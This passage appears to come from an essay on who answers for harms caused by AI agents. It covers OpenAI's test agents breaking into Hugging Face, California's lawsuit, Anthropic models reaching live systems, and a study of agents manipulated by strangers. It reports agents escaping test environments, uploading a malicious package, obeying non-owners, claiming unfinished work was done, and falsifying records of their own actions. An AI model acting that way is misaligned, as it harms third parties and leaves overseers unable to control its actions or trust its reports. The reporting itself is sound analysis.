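Speed mattered once the attack began. Sources told Bloomberg that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). But OpenAI had about six weeks to act between the first observation and the break-in, and two weeks after its staff decided to let the test continue. The company says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified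 the board a week earlier, but that information hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI also admits that it wasn't running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests, although it used them widely elsewhere. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved the monitors after studying what had happened, so the estimate benefits from hindsight, but it still makes it hard to argue that nobody could have done anything.

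OpenAI took responsibility as a company and named no individual. It delayed its largest planned training run and now requires monitoring for more of its tests. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

California alleges that the new arrangements soon failed. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint describes an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the resulting alert was among the most severe, staff missed the 30-minute deadline less than a month after OpenAI announced it.

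### The lawsuits so far

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in California in late September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". It wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. Those parties could in principle include an individual manager.

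The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted every customer who read a misleading statement, the total would be far higher. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than either penalty.

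OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but the same problem at other laboratories wouldn't excuse OpenAI from answering for its own.

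Criminal charges look harder to bring because of the problem of intent that Paul Ohm raised in the Senate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that no individual directed the agents. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

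Fifteen states have also jointly asked OpenAI for information, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The published accounts of these cases report no penalties against OpenAI.

### Anthropic's tests

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three similar cases, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models had entered the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September.

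Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

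A person who believed she was in a drill would have a decent excuse for breaking into a computer, at least until she noticed real customers' names. Anthropic's criticism of its models is reasonable because the same limit applies to them. But whoever set up the tests could have prevented the break-ins by checking the connection before starting, when there was no hurry.

Anthropic found the first three cases by looking back, after its staff had missed the chance to stop them. The company identified itself, as OpenAI had, but the assessment does not publicly hold any individual responsible. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation also covers Anthropic, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining the company, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

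### Finding the right person to ask

The five cases differ more in whom outsiders could identify than in whether somebody could have prevented the harm.

| Case | Best chance to intervene | Publicly identified | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes before trading opened | The company | $460 million loss and $12 million penalty |
| Uber in Tempe | Seconds for the driver, months for the company | The driver and the company | Probation for the driver, private settlement by the company |
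| Matplotlib | Any time before publication | Nobody | An anonymous apology |
| OpenAI | About six weeks | The company | Lawsuits and investigations, delayed training |
| Anthropic | Before the tests began | The company | Investigations |

When outsiders could identify a company, they could question it, and sometimes it could pay. Knight is the clearest example because a rule already made the broker answerable for its controls, so the SEC didn't need to find a guilty employee. Air Canada was just as easy to identify when its chatbot gave bad advice.

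Tempe is the only one of the five cases in which an individual received a criminal punishment. The cases differ too much to show that courts protect companies and punish workers. Somebody died in Tempe, and watching television while supervising a car is much worse than forgetting to update a server. But the comparison does suggest that the outcome depends on which authority gets the case. A financial regulator looked for bad controls and penalised a company, while the prosecutors in Tempe looked for a crime and charged the driver.

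Knowing everyone's identity doesn't settle who is responsible. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, file access and a place to chat, then had 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks, some of whom tried to make the agents misbehave. In one of the 11 case studies, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, and the agent ended up disabling its owner's email setup. The team knew who had asked, who owned the agent and which software it ran on, but could still make a case against the person who asked, the owner who hadn't restricted the agent, or the companies that had built it.

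Other agents in the study obeyed strangers, accepted false identities or reported finishing work they hadn't finished. Since the researchers were looking for failures, their results don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use. But they show that an agent can take orders from someone other than its owner, so identifying the owner may not reveal who told the agent to act.

### Who writes the account

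Famous incidents are not a representative sample. Knight lost an enormous sum in public, and Shambaugh had a blog where he could describe what happened to him. If an agent sent £40,000 to the wrong Harlow, hardly anyone outside the two companies would hear about it. Hindsight also makes the warnings before a disaster seem more obvious than they were. An employee at Knight who stopped work for every automatic email might soon have lost their job.

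The quality of the accounts also varies. The SEC and the NTSB are independent of the companies they investigate, though Knight agreed to the SEC's order as a settlement. In the Matplotlib case, the only account of the operator's role comes from the operator.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote much of the record of their own failures. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to the complaint. Not all of these were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial, but the public reports left out about two-thirds of them.

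OpenAI deserves some credit for letting two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices reading records that companies normally keep private. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. However, OpenAI chose which dates the reviewers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. It also acknowledged that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

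The reviewers studied what the agents did and why. They did not investigate how OpenAI had handled the incident, so Hugging Face can't learn from their report why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The reviewers had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The falsifications were small, but investigators can no longer assume that an agent's record of its own actions is accurate.
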